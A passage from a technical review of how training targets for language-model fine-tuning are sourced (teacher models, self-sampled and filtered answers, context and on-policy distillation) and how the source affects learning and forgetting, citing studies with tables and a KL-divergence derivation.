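The biggest change since Alpaca is the length of the answers. Lambert gives approximate sizes of 52,000 prompts and 10 million tokens for Alpaca, 1 million prompts and 500 million tokens for Tülu 3 (2024), and 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens for OpenThoughts 3. These average roughly 190, 500 and 8,300 tokens per prompt. Most of the extra length in OpenThoughts 3 is presumably reasoning.

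### Does a stronger teacher give better targets?

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early reason to doubt that better models write better targets. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But training on these conversations did not improve scores on any of the team's tests of knowledge and coding, and sometimes lowered them.

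The student models had learned ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training, it did so in 81%, compared with 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone before training and 98% after. Crowd workers who didn't know the subject were unlikely to notice when a confident, tidy answer was wrong.

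The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20, and training on the general conversations lowered this to 15. Training instead on about 6,000 question–answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised it to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. So imitation of a specific skill worked fairly well. (Even this is hard to interpret, because the test counts only exact matches. Chatty targets could lower the score, and targets of a few words could raise it, without any change in what the model knows.)

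Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broadly matching ChatGPT would require either a much better base model or an enormous amount of imitation data. They acknowledged that they had tried only fairly simple ways of collecting the data.

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger models make better teachers. They had 20 teacher models answer the same 100,000 prompts, then trained five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of answers. Bigger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 beat the 27-billion one with almost every base model, and Llama 3.1 70B beat the 405B version. There were exceptions, and Qwen2.5-72B was one of the two best teachers overall.

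They explain this by compatibility, since a small model may struggle to learn from a large model's answers. They measure compatibility by the student's average loss on the teacher's answers before training, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. They then gave teachers a score that is lower when this loss is high, and it predicted the best teacher better than almost any alternative they tried. Students also tended to do better with teachers from their own model family. Using a reward model to choose the best of five answers from one teacher improved the students only slightly over taking an answer at random.

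These results measure chat quality as judged by GPT models. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 came last of seven teachers by a wide margin, with an average score of 5.7 compared with 16.2 for Qwen2.5-72B. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judges gave GPT-4 low scores because its answers were shorter. If so, the same preference for length and style could also be raising the scores of some smaller teachers. The experiments show that a teacher's size is a poor predictor of how highly these judges will score its student, but they don't show that stronger teachers fail to pass on more ability.

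Students clearly gain ability when the targets include worked steps and researchers measure correct answers. In the Scale AI experiments, the student's best score on GSM8K was 68.2%, up from 15.0% before training, compared with the teacher's 94.6%. Its best score on database queries was 74.1%, up from 23.7% and close to the teacher's 77.3%. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the format, since the first 1,000 examples produced a disproportionate share of it, but scores kept rising for tens of thousands of examples after that.

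Since 2025, developers have used reasoning traces to extend this approach to harder problems. A trace gives the student a target for each step of a solution, where an ordinary chat answer may show only the result. Datasets are also much larger than in Gudibande and colleagues' ChatGPT imitation experiments. OpenThoughts 3 has more than 60 times as many tokens as the largest dataset they used. This is broadly consistent with their conclusion that a huge dataset or a better base model might close the gap, since developers now have both. Wide adoption of traces is only indirect evidence that they work, though, because developers have usually changed the base model, the prompts and the teacher at the same time.

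A teacher therefore has to be good enough to solve the problems, but a stronger one may add little. In a preliminary test on GSM8K, Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good teachers, so they used the Llama model, which was cheaper and faster. The choice of teacher also depends on access. Lambert notes that companies with closed models stopped returning full reasoning traces, which pushed developers towards open models whose traces they can collect in full.

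The choice of teacher for reasoning depends partly on its compatibility with the student. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for computer security, finds that a teacher's accuracy alone doesn't determine how well its reasoning transfers. The developers chose each teacher by how explicitly it spelled out its reasoning, and matched this to the student's capacity.

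## How are targets sampled from a frozen copy of the model itself?

A developer without a suitable teacher can have the model write its own targets. The procedure is the same as for synthetic targets, except that a frozen copy of the model replaces the teacher. It's less obvious why this would teach the model anything, since the model could already produce every answer in the dataset.

### Why unfiltered samples teach nothing on average

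Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B a probability of 0.3 at some position. Training pushes A's score up by 0.3 when A is the target and down by 0.7 when B is the target. Samples from the model have A at that position 70% of the time, so the average push on A is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

The same cancellation happens for whole answers. The gradient of log p(y | x) is ∇p(y | x) / p(y | x), where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. Averaging this over the model's own samples gives

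Σ p(y | x) · ∇p(y | x) / p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The sum runs over every possible answer, and the result is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the weights are.

Real datasets are finite, so the updates from different samples never cancel exactly. Ten samples might contain A eight times by chance, and training on them would move the model's probability of A towards 0.8. Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect directly in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) by training Qwen3-32B on its own unedited answers to a broad set of chat prompts. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell at every practical learning rate. Reducing the learning rate to zero over the run stopped the score from falling indefinitely, but the score didn't recover.

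The lab's tentative explanation is that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so each update moves the weights a little, and the dataset then no longer matches the model. With unlimited samples, the loss would still be lowest at the starting weights, so the damage probably came from sampling noise rather than from flaws in the answers.

A filter, an extra prompt or a change in how tokens are sampled from the copy can shift the balance in a helpful direction.

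### Keeping only the answers that pass a check

STaR (2022) has a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, then keeps the samples that reach the correct final answer. Later methods such as ReST-EM repeat the cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning for several rounds. Developers often call a single round "rejection-sampling fine-tuning". *Retaining by Doing* treats it as the typical first step in training when there are no human-written answers.

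All the new information comes from checking which samples are correct. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, removing the wrong answers from its samples leaves a dataset that the model would have been very unlikely to produce by chance. Training on that dataset makes successful attempts more likely. This does little for a problem the model never solves, because none of its samples pass the check.

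Some methods don't need known answers. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two options: keeping the answer that most samples agree on, and having the model judge its own samples. It warns that using the same model to generate and judge samples can amplify the model's biases. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), the model similarly samples several solutions, checks them itself and is trained on those that pass.

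*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) tests how much the quality of the check matters when a model writes programs. The check ran each program and kept only those that launched cleanly. On kinds of task kept out of training, 8.8% of the starting model's programs passed. The gains compounded over three rounds, and the final model beat the starting one on all 25 held-out tasks. The paper also varied the check's precision, meaning the share of accepted programs that were correct, from 25% to 100%. The improvement rose roughly linearly with the amount of correct material in the data.

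This contrasts with the experiment in which Chan and colleagues found no significant benefit from removing a strong teacher's wrong answers. The difference makes sense. A teacher's wrong answer may still contain steps that the student couldn't have written, but a model's own wrong answer contains nothing new to it. (Repeated rounds of selection can also make a model's answers less varied.)

### How far does filtering move the model?

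Filtering a model's own samples gives the smallest possible change, measured by KL divergence, that rules out every rejected answer. The proof is short.

Let p(y) be the probability that the frozen copy gives answer y to a prompt, and let α be the acceptance rate, the total probability of the answers that pass the check. Keeping only accepted samples produces a distribution p⁺(y), which equals p(y) / α for answers that pass and 0 for the rest.

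Now take any distribution r that puts weight only on accepted answers. It could be a teacher's answers after the same filter. For an accepted answer, p(y) = α p⁺(y), so

KL(r‖p) = Σ r(y) log [r(y) / p(y)]

= Σ r(y) log [r(y) / (α p⁺(y))]

= −log α + KL(r‖p⁺)

The last line follows because the probabilities in r add up to 1. The term −log α depends only on the model and the check, so no choice of r can reduce it. The other term is zero when r equals p⁺ and positive otherwise. The model's own accepted answers are therefore the closest possible target, at a cost of −log α. (Lee and colleagues prove this in their paper on safety training.)

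For example, suppose there are four possible answers, A, B, C and D, and only A and B pass the check.

| | Frozen copy | Frozen copy, filtered | Teacher, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (passes) | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| B (passes) | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| C (fails) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| D (fails) | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the frozen copy | 0 | 2.81 nats | 4.12 nats |

The acceptance rate is 0.06, and −log 0.06 is 2.81 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). The teacher's answers add another 1.31 nats because the teacher puts much more probability on B than on A, while B is one fifth as likely as A under the model.

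A strict check on a weak model rejects most samples, which moves the target distribution further from the model's own and requires more sampling. At a 90% acceptance rate, the target is only 0.11 nats from the model. At 6%, it is much further away, and the developer needs about 17 samples for each one kept.

Adding an instruction to the prompt can save most of that sampling. Suppose that an instruction raises the copy's probability of A to 0.5 and of B to 0.4. Nine in ten samples then pass the filter, and those that pass are 56% A and 44% B. Their divergence from the original model is 3.02 nats, slightly more than the minimum of 2.81 but well below the teacher's 4.12. An instruction that strongly favoured B could produce answers that diverge more from the original model than the teacher's do.

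In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether the targets closest to a model's existing predictions also do the least damage to its other abilities. They took a small network that had learned to classify images of both digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 7 as 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and many different labellings were equally accurate. They worked out which fully accurate labelling was closest to the network's existing predictions. SFT on that labelling preserved more of the network's ability to classify clothing than RL did, and RL preserved more than SFT on an arbitrary correct labelling.

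According to the derivation, this closest labelling should be the network's own predictions with the wrong-parity labels removed and the rest scaled up. The experiment is therefore almost a perfect version of training on filtered samples. A language model has too many possible answers for developers to calculate the target exactly, so they have to approximate it with a limited number of samples.

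The result also concerns distance, not quality. If A and B both pass but B is much better, the closest target still consists mostly of A.

### Removing the prompt that produced the answer

A frozen copy of the model can write better answers than the model being trained if its prompt includes extra text. In context distillation, a developer puts instructions or examples before each prompt, samples answers from the frozen copy, and deletes the extra text before training. The answers are sampled from p(y | c, x), where c is the extra text and x is the prompt, but training raises p(y | x). Because these distributions differ, the gradient updates don't average to zero, and the model learns to answer as if the extra text were there.

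Self-Instruct, the source of Alpaca's 175 starting tasks, used self-generated targets, unlike Alpaca. It prompted GPT-3, a base model, with several example tasks, and GPT-3 continued the pattern with new instructions and answers. Self-Instruct then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these without the example tasks in the prompt, which taught it to follow instructions directly.

Dromedary, an assistant from 2023, used a list of written principles in a similar way. The developers put the principles and a few worked examples of applying them before each prompt, and a base LLaMA model generated the answers. They then fine-tuned the model on the prompts and answers, without the principles or examples.

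With a base model, the examples have to show everything about how an assistant answers, including the format and when to stop. They affect every answer in the dataset, so poorly chosen examples do a lot of harm. The samples may also be quite unlikely under the base model once the examples are removed. A tuned model already answers in the right format, so it needs no examples and its samples start out closer to on-policy. Developers usually sample from a tuned model for a narrower purpose, such as getting more correct solutions or more refusals. A tuned model also has more existing behaviour that training can damage, as the fall in Qwen3-32B's instruction following showed.

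Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, measured how much extra text can help a tuned model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the correct call to a software tool in 42% of test cases. With an expert's answer to the same request in its prompt, it succeeded every time. That isn't surprising when the answer is in the prompt, but the team also read 50 of the model's reasoning traces and found them all valid. The prompted model stayed fairly close to the original too, at a divergence of 0.68 nats. A model fine-tuned directly on the expert answers ended up 1.26 nats away. (Asking a model to rewrite a reference answer is a closely related technique.)

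The answers can still refer to the deleted text. A model given a passage may begin with "Based on the text...", and a student trained on its output can learn to use the phrase even when there is no text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues saw this in their own students. They mostly fixed it by leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss, though they call this a heuristic.

### Changing how the copy picks its tokens

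Sampling settings can affect what the model learns even if the developer keeps every answer and adds nothing to the prompt. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems from a frozen copy of the model. They removed only empty and one-line answers, then trained the model on the rest without running any of the code. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent contest problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's first-attempt success rate rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Five other models improved by 2.1 to 7.5 points.

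The method, from Apple, depends on two common sampling settings. Temperature divides every token's score by a constant before the scores become probabilities, so a temperature above 1 raises the probability of unlikely tokens. Truncation discards all but the most likely tokens. Together they change the distribution the samples come from, and SFT moves the model towards the changed distribution.

Zhang and colleagues think this helps because code contains two kinds of position. At some positions, only one token is right. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.9 and a hundred wrong tokens share the other 0.1 equally. If truncation keeps only the ten most likely tokens, the right token's probability rises to about 0.99. At other positions, several tokens begin equally good solutions. Truncation keeps all of these, and a higher temperature makes their probabilities more equal. After training,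 developers can sample from the model at a fairly high temperature, which helps it try different approaches, with fewer wrong tokens than before.

Adjusting the original model's temperature helped much less. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% across all the temperatures tested. In a separate search over training settings, the best run with truncation reached 49.7%, higher than any run without it. This is consistent with the zero-gradient argument, which implies that training on samples drawn at a temperature of 1 without truncation should have no effect on average.

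Apple's result is compatible with Thinking Machines Lab's, because the lab left the samples unmodified and measured a different ability. Zhang and colleagues also found that their 30-billion-parameter models' scores on mathematics, general coding and code understanding stayed broadly stable. This makes it less likely that the gains came with large losses in other abilities, at least for the larger models, though those tests don't measure instruction following.

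### What freezing gives up

Sampling from a frozen copy is convenient because a developer can generate the dataset once, inspect it, and reuse it for as many training runs as needed. However, the samples become increasingly off-policy as training changes the model.

*Retaining by Doing* shows that sampling targets from a frozen copy can increase forgetting even when every target is correct. Its "Self-SFT" baseline took tuned Llama and Qwen models and trained them for two epochs on their own correct answers, all sampled before training began. This lowered scores on unrelated tasks more than RL did for a similar gain on the new task. A smaller learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then scored lower on the new task, even with more epochs. Sampling fresh answers at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting substantially.

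Some pilot runs suggest that samples can go out of date quickly. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training a model to think less before answering. The model's accuracy stayed at 49% after about three passes over its own current correct answers, but fell by 5 to 14 points with four recipes that used other text. Answers from one training stage earlier were already too old to count as the model's own. These comparisons were small and preliminary, so the results are only suggestive. They also show that a few passes over a fixed set need not lower accuracy on the task in question.

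### Sampling throughout training

In on-policy distillation, the model in training generates each answer, and the frozen copy only computes the probability of each token. Training then raises the probability of tokens to which the copy assigns a higher probability than the model does, and lowers it for tokens to which the copy assigns a lower one. Because the answers come from the current model, any drift from the copy's behaviour appears in the next answers, where training can correct it.

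Thinking Machines Lab sampled chat answers from the original Qwen3-8B to limit what the model lost when it was trained on internal company documents. Training on the documents alone raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 43%, but cut its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 85% to 45%. When the sampled chat answers made up 30% of the training data, the model scored 79% on IFEval and 36% on the documents. On-policy distillation, in which the original model scored each token the trained model generated, then raised these scores to 83% and 41%.

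Using a frozen copy restores old behaviour but can't add anything new, because the copy is just the earlier model. Two methods from 2026 solve this limitation by giving the scoring copy extra text.

- Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), the method that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues propose, shows the copy an expert's answer to the same prompt. The copy's weights are usually a running average of the student's recent weights, so it isn't frozen.
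- Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) shows the copy feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message or a successful attempt at the same problem. In one example, the student writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With that feedback in its prompt, the copy gives a lower probability to the few tokens that caused the mistake.

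In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B to compare SDPO with an offline alternative that uses the same extra information. For the alternative, they sampled answers from the initial model with feedback in its prompt and used the successful ones for SFT. They also tested GRPO, a widely used RL method that samples several attempts at each problem and rewards the better ones.

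| | LiveCodeBench v6 | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| SFT on the prompted model's successes | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SFT on frozen samples did surprisingly well here. It achieved about 70% of SDPO's improvement and slightly more than GRPO's, though with a little more forgetting than either. It also needed twice as many generated answers as SDPO for the same number of training steps. (The models trained and were tested on the same 131 problems. A random half of the tests provided the feedback and the full set decided the score. The figures show how well each method learns to solve particular problems, and they aren't comparable with Apple's.)

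Fresher samples may not account for all of the 6.1-point gap, because SDPO also trains on the copy's probabilities for many possible tokens at each position, while SFT trains only on the token in the text. The SDFT experiments help separate these two effects. On the tool-use task, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained two students on a fixed set of the prompted model's answers, one using the text and the other using the model's probabilities. Both students did better than ordinary SFT on the expert answers but worse than SDFT, so fresh samples seem to help in their own right.

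Keeping the scoring copy frozen lowers SDPO's score only slightly. SDPO reached 48.8% with a frozen copy, 49.3% with a running average of the student's weights, and 50.6% with a copy that could move only a limited distance from the initial one. When the copy used the student's latest weights, the best score was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. SDPO can therefore use a frozen copy, as long as the student's answers are up to date.

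Because it has to generate fresh samples, SDFT needed about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary SFT and took four times as long. It also depends on the model making good use of an example in its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model learned less from SDFT than from ordinary SFT, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions scored four and seven points higher with SDFT. It was also difficult to use SDFT to teach a model to write out its reasoning if it didn't already do so.

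Continual sampling doesn't fully prevent drift either. Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *iSDFT* that many small steps, each close to the current student, can still add up to a large change. Their version limits how strongly the expert's answer influences each token and adds a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the original model. It learned the new task better than SDFT in seven of eight comparisons and matched it in the other. In 73% of tests of existing abilities, the model stayed within half a point of its original score, compared with 52% for the best alternative.

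Extra text in the copy's prompt may also harm models trained to reason at length. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri et al., 2026) tested five such models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families on competition mathematics. Self-distillation with extra information, such as a worked solution, reduced accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms, equivalent to a fall from 60% to about 50%. But SDFT raised the accuracy of another reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, while its answers became only slightly shorter. The medical questions were the task it had trained on, and they may need less long reasoning than competition problems, so this gain doesn't rule out a loss like the one Kaur and colleagues found.

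## Does the source change what a model learns and what it forgets?

The source of the targets often has a large effect on both what a model learns and what it forgets. In most comparisons, models learned mathematics and programming better from another model's answers than from a person's. They also tended to keep more of their other abilities when trained on text close to what they would have written. Researchers agree much less about what causes these effects.

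### Human and model answers to the same questions

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) ran an early controlled comparison in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They started with five datasets of questions with human-written solutions and had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same questions. They then trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, both already tuned as assistants, on each set of answers. No training set had more than 1,000 questions.

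The table gives the percentage of test questions each student then got right on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), algebra, and multiple-choice common-sense questions with human explanations (ECQA).

| | Before training | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| Mistral, algebra | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| Mistral, ECQA | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
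| Llama, GSM8K | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama, algebra | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| Llama, ECQA | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |

Training on the human answers raised Mistral's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, by 2.1 points, while training on GPT-4's answers raised it by 18.4. With the two programming datasets included, the model-written answers did better than the human ones in 19 of 20 comparisons, though some of Llama's margins were tiny.

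The source also affected how much the models forgot. Training on the human ECQA explanations cut Mistral's GSM8K score from 41.3% to 25.8%, while training on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions raised it to 46.2%. Llama's score fell from 35.0% to 13.2% with the human explanations and rose to 37.9% with GPT-4's. After training on algebra, though, Llama's GSM8K score was about the same with either source.

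### Is it the extra detail?

A common explanation at the time was that models write out more of their working than people do. The human algebra solutions averaged 162 tokens, and GPT-4's averaged 327. Ren and colleagues tested this explanation by asking GPT-4 for even more detail. In one version it solved each problem step by step, and in another it expanded the human solution while keeping its style.

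Neither version worked better than GPT-4's ordinary answers. On GSM8K, Mistral scored 59.7% after training on the ordinary answers, which averaged 180 tokens. It scored 57.4% with the step-by-step answers (283 tokens) and 50.6% with the expanded human ones (315 tokens). On algebra, the scores were 30.2%, 23.9% and 22.3%, in the same order.

So detail beyond what GPT-4 writes by default seems useless or slightly harmful. But expanding the human answers raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 43.4% to 50.6%, closing nearly half of the gap to GPT-4's answers.

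Ren and colleagues think the rest comes from familiarity, which they measure as low perplexity under the student before training. Model-written answers were much more predictable to both students than human-written ones, even when a different model had written them. They suggest this is because models share much of their pretraining data, and perhaps because different models converge on similar internal representations.

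To test familiarity separately from content, the researchers had GPT-4 and Claude write answers and then paraphrase them, and sorted the versions by perplexity. Mistral scored 60.0% on GSM8K after training on versions of GPT-4's answers with an average perplexity of 2.2, and 54.7% after training on versions with an average of 5.6. Training on the lower-perplexity version gave better results in all twelve such comparisons, by 0.1 to 10.7 points. This is good evidence that wording matters even when the meaning stays the same, although a paraphrase may also lose a little clarity.

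A model's own answers can be worse training targets than human-written ones, even though they are more familiar to it. Ren and colleagues sampled up to five answers to each question from Mistral, kept one that reached the correct result, and dropped the question if none did. On ECQA, training on these answers gave 58.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human-written ones. When the researchers read the samples, they found that many reached the right option through unsound reasoning. This reasoning went into the training set because they had checked only the option.

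Training Mistral on its own answers worked better than training it on human ones for algebra (25.7% against 20.6%) and slightly better for GSM8K (44.9% against 43.4%), but far worse than training it on GPT-4's for both. That isn't surprising, since dropping the questions Mistral failed leaves a smaller and easier dataset. The team concluded that a good target has to be both familiar and correct. In line with this, Mistral's answers worked about as well as GPT-4's once GPT-4 had corrected their mistakes with as few changes as possible.

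### Mixing a model's own answers with human ones

A model's own correct answers are more useful when another source covers the questions it fails. Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) tested this with the same Mistral model in *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models*. For each training question, they used the model's own answer if it was correct. Otherwise they had the model restate the reference answer in its own words, and they used the reference answer only if the restatement was wrong too. On GSM8K, 49.5% of the training targets were the model's own answers, 42.1% were restatements and 8.4% were reference answers.

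They trained the model on GSM8K, on short Python programs (MBPP), or on questions about a passage (a version of Natural Questions). They measured forgetting by the model's average score on four general tests, which was 64.6% before this training.

| | Score on the new task: before, reference answers, mixture | Average on the general tests: reference answers, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.3, 53.4, 56.9 | 60.2, 62.1 |
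| MBPP | 22.2, 32.8, 39.4 | 61.9, 63.6 |
| Natural Questions | 64.7, 60.0, 67.1 | 58.8, 62.1 |

The mixture did better on every new task and roughly halved the forgetting. More than half of the drop in scores from training on reference answers came from one test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The Natural Questions scores may be biased towards the model's own phrasing because the same Mistral model judged the answers, though its judgments matched people's on 86% of a sample.

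Training on GSM8K's reference answers raised Mistral's score by 13.1 points in these experiments, but by only 2.1 points in the experiments by Ren and colleagues described earlier. Human answers can therefore teach the model some mathematics, and the size of the gap between sources depends heavily on the training setup.

### Reinforcement learning and on-policy text

Two 2025 studies compared forgetting in SFT and RL. If RL causes less forgetting, that could be because it trains on on-policy text.

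In *Retaining by Doing*, Princeton researchers trained four tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering exam questions (MMLU), or solving Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average drop in performance across the other two tasks, competition mathematics, and two safety tests. They used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B for ordinary SFT and GRPO for RL.

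The table gives the gain on the new task followed by the drop elsewhere, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, RL | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

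SFT taught instruction following better than RL did, but it caused more forgetting in every case, often much more. For example, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after RL on the same task.

The researchers also tested two other differences between RL and SFT. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models learned IFEval. REINFORCE, a simpler method that doesn't compare each answer with the model's other attempts, learned less than GRPO but mostly caused about as little forgetting. These results left on-policy text as the main candidate for explaining why RL causes less forgetting. SFT on answers that the model had generated during an RL run supported this explanation, since it gave almost the same gains as RL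 with only slightly more forgetting.

The researchers also offer an intuition for why RL protects old abilities. Maximising the RL objective is equivalent to minimising KL(model‖ideal), while SFT minimises KL(ideal‖model), which penalises a model heavily for missing anything in the ideal distribution. In a simulation with bell curves, RL preserved more when the model had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. SFT shifted probability from the old curve to cover the new target, while RL moved the new curve towards the target and left the old one mostly alone, though RL also began to forget when the target was far away. When the model was a single curve, SFT preserved more, as its heavier penalty for omissions would suggest.

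### Does distance from the starting model explain forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues argue for a more specific explanation. They say that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task, whatever method moves them. They measure this distance as

average over new-task prompts x of KL(p₀(· | x) ‖ p(· | x))

where p₀ is the model before training and p is the model afterwards. Anyone can measure this without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

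"RL's Razor" compared RL with SFT by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Because aggressive training settings can themselves cause forgetting, it tested dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Scores on six unrelated tests fell as the model learned through SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, but barely changed with RL. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

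In the small image-classification experiment, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training runs. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34–58%, and changes in the network's internal activations for 52–55%. In the language models, KL divergence still accounted for 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also separated the effect of fresh text from that of lowering the probability of wrong answers, which RL also does. One method sampled from the current model and trained only on correct answers, making it SFT on continually refreshed targets, and it behaved like GRPO. Another method, which lowered the probability of wrong answers but used a fixed dataset, behaved like SFT. Fresh sampling therefore seems to be what matters, which agrees with the Princeton results.

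The Princeton researchers disagree about KL divergence. They measured it for their two smallest models, including the runs trained on the models' own correct answers. The table gives the drop in performance on other tasks, followed by the KL divergence.

| | Self-generated targets | Llama-3.3-70B's targets | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9, 52.4 | 26.2, 61.1 | 1.6, 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6, 39.3 | 28.9, 48.4 | 0.3, 4.1 |
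| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3, 796.7 | 24.2, 1254.7 | −0.6, 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0, 25.0 | 6.2, 47.8 | 0.6, 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0, 3.0 | 11.9, 9.2 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5, 896.1 | 29.5, 846.6 | 0.9, 34.9 |

RL has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But KL poorly predicts which of the two kinds of SFT causes more forgetting, since the run with the higher KL had more forgetting in only two of the six rows. Across all the runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52.

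Some of this mismatch may come from how KL was measured. The Princeton researchers estimated it from 100 examples, and figures from different tasks may not be comparable, because the two models can diverge more over a longer answer. Comparing figures within one row avoids most of that comparability problem, but KL is often misleading there too. A very small KL seems to be a good sign, but KL doesn't seem precise enough to choose between two sets of SFT targets.

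Self-generated targets caused less forgetting than the 70-billion-parameter model's in three cases and more in the other three.

### Even a stronger model's answers can damage reasoning

In 2026, researchers tested whether training a model on another model's text damages abilities largely unrelated to that text. They had various teacher models answer Alpaca's general chat prompts, then trained student models on the answers using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The students then attempted 200 problems from each of four tests.

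The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU. Some did much worse on the mathematics problems in MATH-500 and on Olympiad problems, although the loss varied widely between student-teacher pairs. The loss was larger on the harder MATH-500 problems. An MMLU answer is a single token, whereas a mathematics problem usually needs a long chain of reasoning, so the damage seems to affect extended reasoning in particular. A few of Alpaca's prompts are simple mathematics questions, but removing them didn't change the result.

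Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, found a similar loss when the training text was itself mathematics. They trained three models with 7 billion parameters on correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and tuned the learning rate for each method. These are average scores on three sets of competition problems:

| | Qwen2.5 base | Qwen2.5 Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen |
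|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.1 | 33.5 | 43.6 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 23.9 | 30.1 | 39.4 |

The solutions helped the base model slightly but made both tuned models worse at the subject the solutions covered. This may explain why GPT-4's answers helped Mistral so much in 2024. Mistral was poor at mathematics and had little skill to lose, while newer models have often been trained extensively in their own way of solving problems.

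### Four hypotheses about the damage

The researchers who used Alpaca's prompts tested four explanations for the loss of reasoning.

Chat answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 harmed Qwen students, even though these teachers were stronger than the students. This suggests that the harm doesn't come only from students inferring a weak teacher's ability from its chat answers and then solving mathematics problems at that level. A line fitted to all the results also predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student were equally good. The teacher's ability did correlate with the damage, but most of that correlation came from Llama teachers, which were poor at mathematics and produced harmful targets.

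Another possible cause, the perplexity of a teacher's answers, was only weakly related to the damage, even though training on unlikely text produces large updates that could disrupt the model. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by a teacher. These lists had higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less harm.

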